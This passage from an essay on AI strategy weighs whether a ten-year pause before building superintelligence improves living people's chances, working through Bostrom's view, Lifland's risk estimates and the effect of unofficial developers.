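This shows that a high risk can be worth taking if the alternative is never to build superintelligence, but not that anyone should hurry, because people who wait can still have the surgery later. On many assumptions, Bostrom favours moving quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pausing briefly, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

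Plan A can be tested against his concern. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 7% of those now alive would die during a ten-year delay and lose their chance of a much longer life. With Lifland's figures, a person's chance of living to see a good outcome is 25% if the companies race. Under Plan A, it is the 72% chance of a good outcome times the 93% chance of surviving the delay, or about 67%, so waiting is clearly better. But if racing carries only a 10% risk and waiting halves it, the chance is 90% with a race and 95% × 93%, or about 88%, with a delay. When waiting halves the risk, a ten-year delay improves a person's chance only if the original risk is above about 13%.

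Waiting looks better than this for two reasons. First, Alexander expects the expert-level AIs of the mid-2030s to cure many diseases during the pause, so fewer people would die while they waited. Second, the calculation leaves out anyone born later. Many people think that future generations matter too, and those generations would lose everything if humanity went extinct but very little from a ten-year delay.

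Unofficial developers weaken the case for a delay, because they still pose a risk while the large companies wait. If they added a separate 3% chance of catastrophe during the ten years, the original risk would have to be above about 18%, instead of 13%, for the delay to be worth it.
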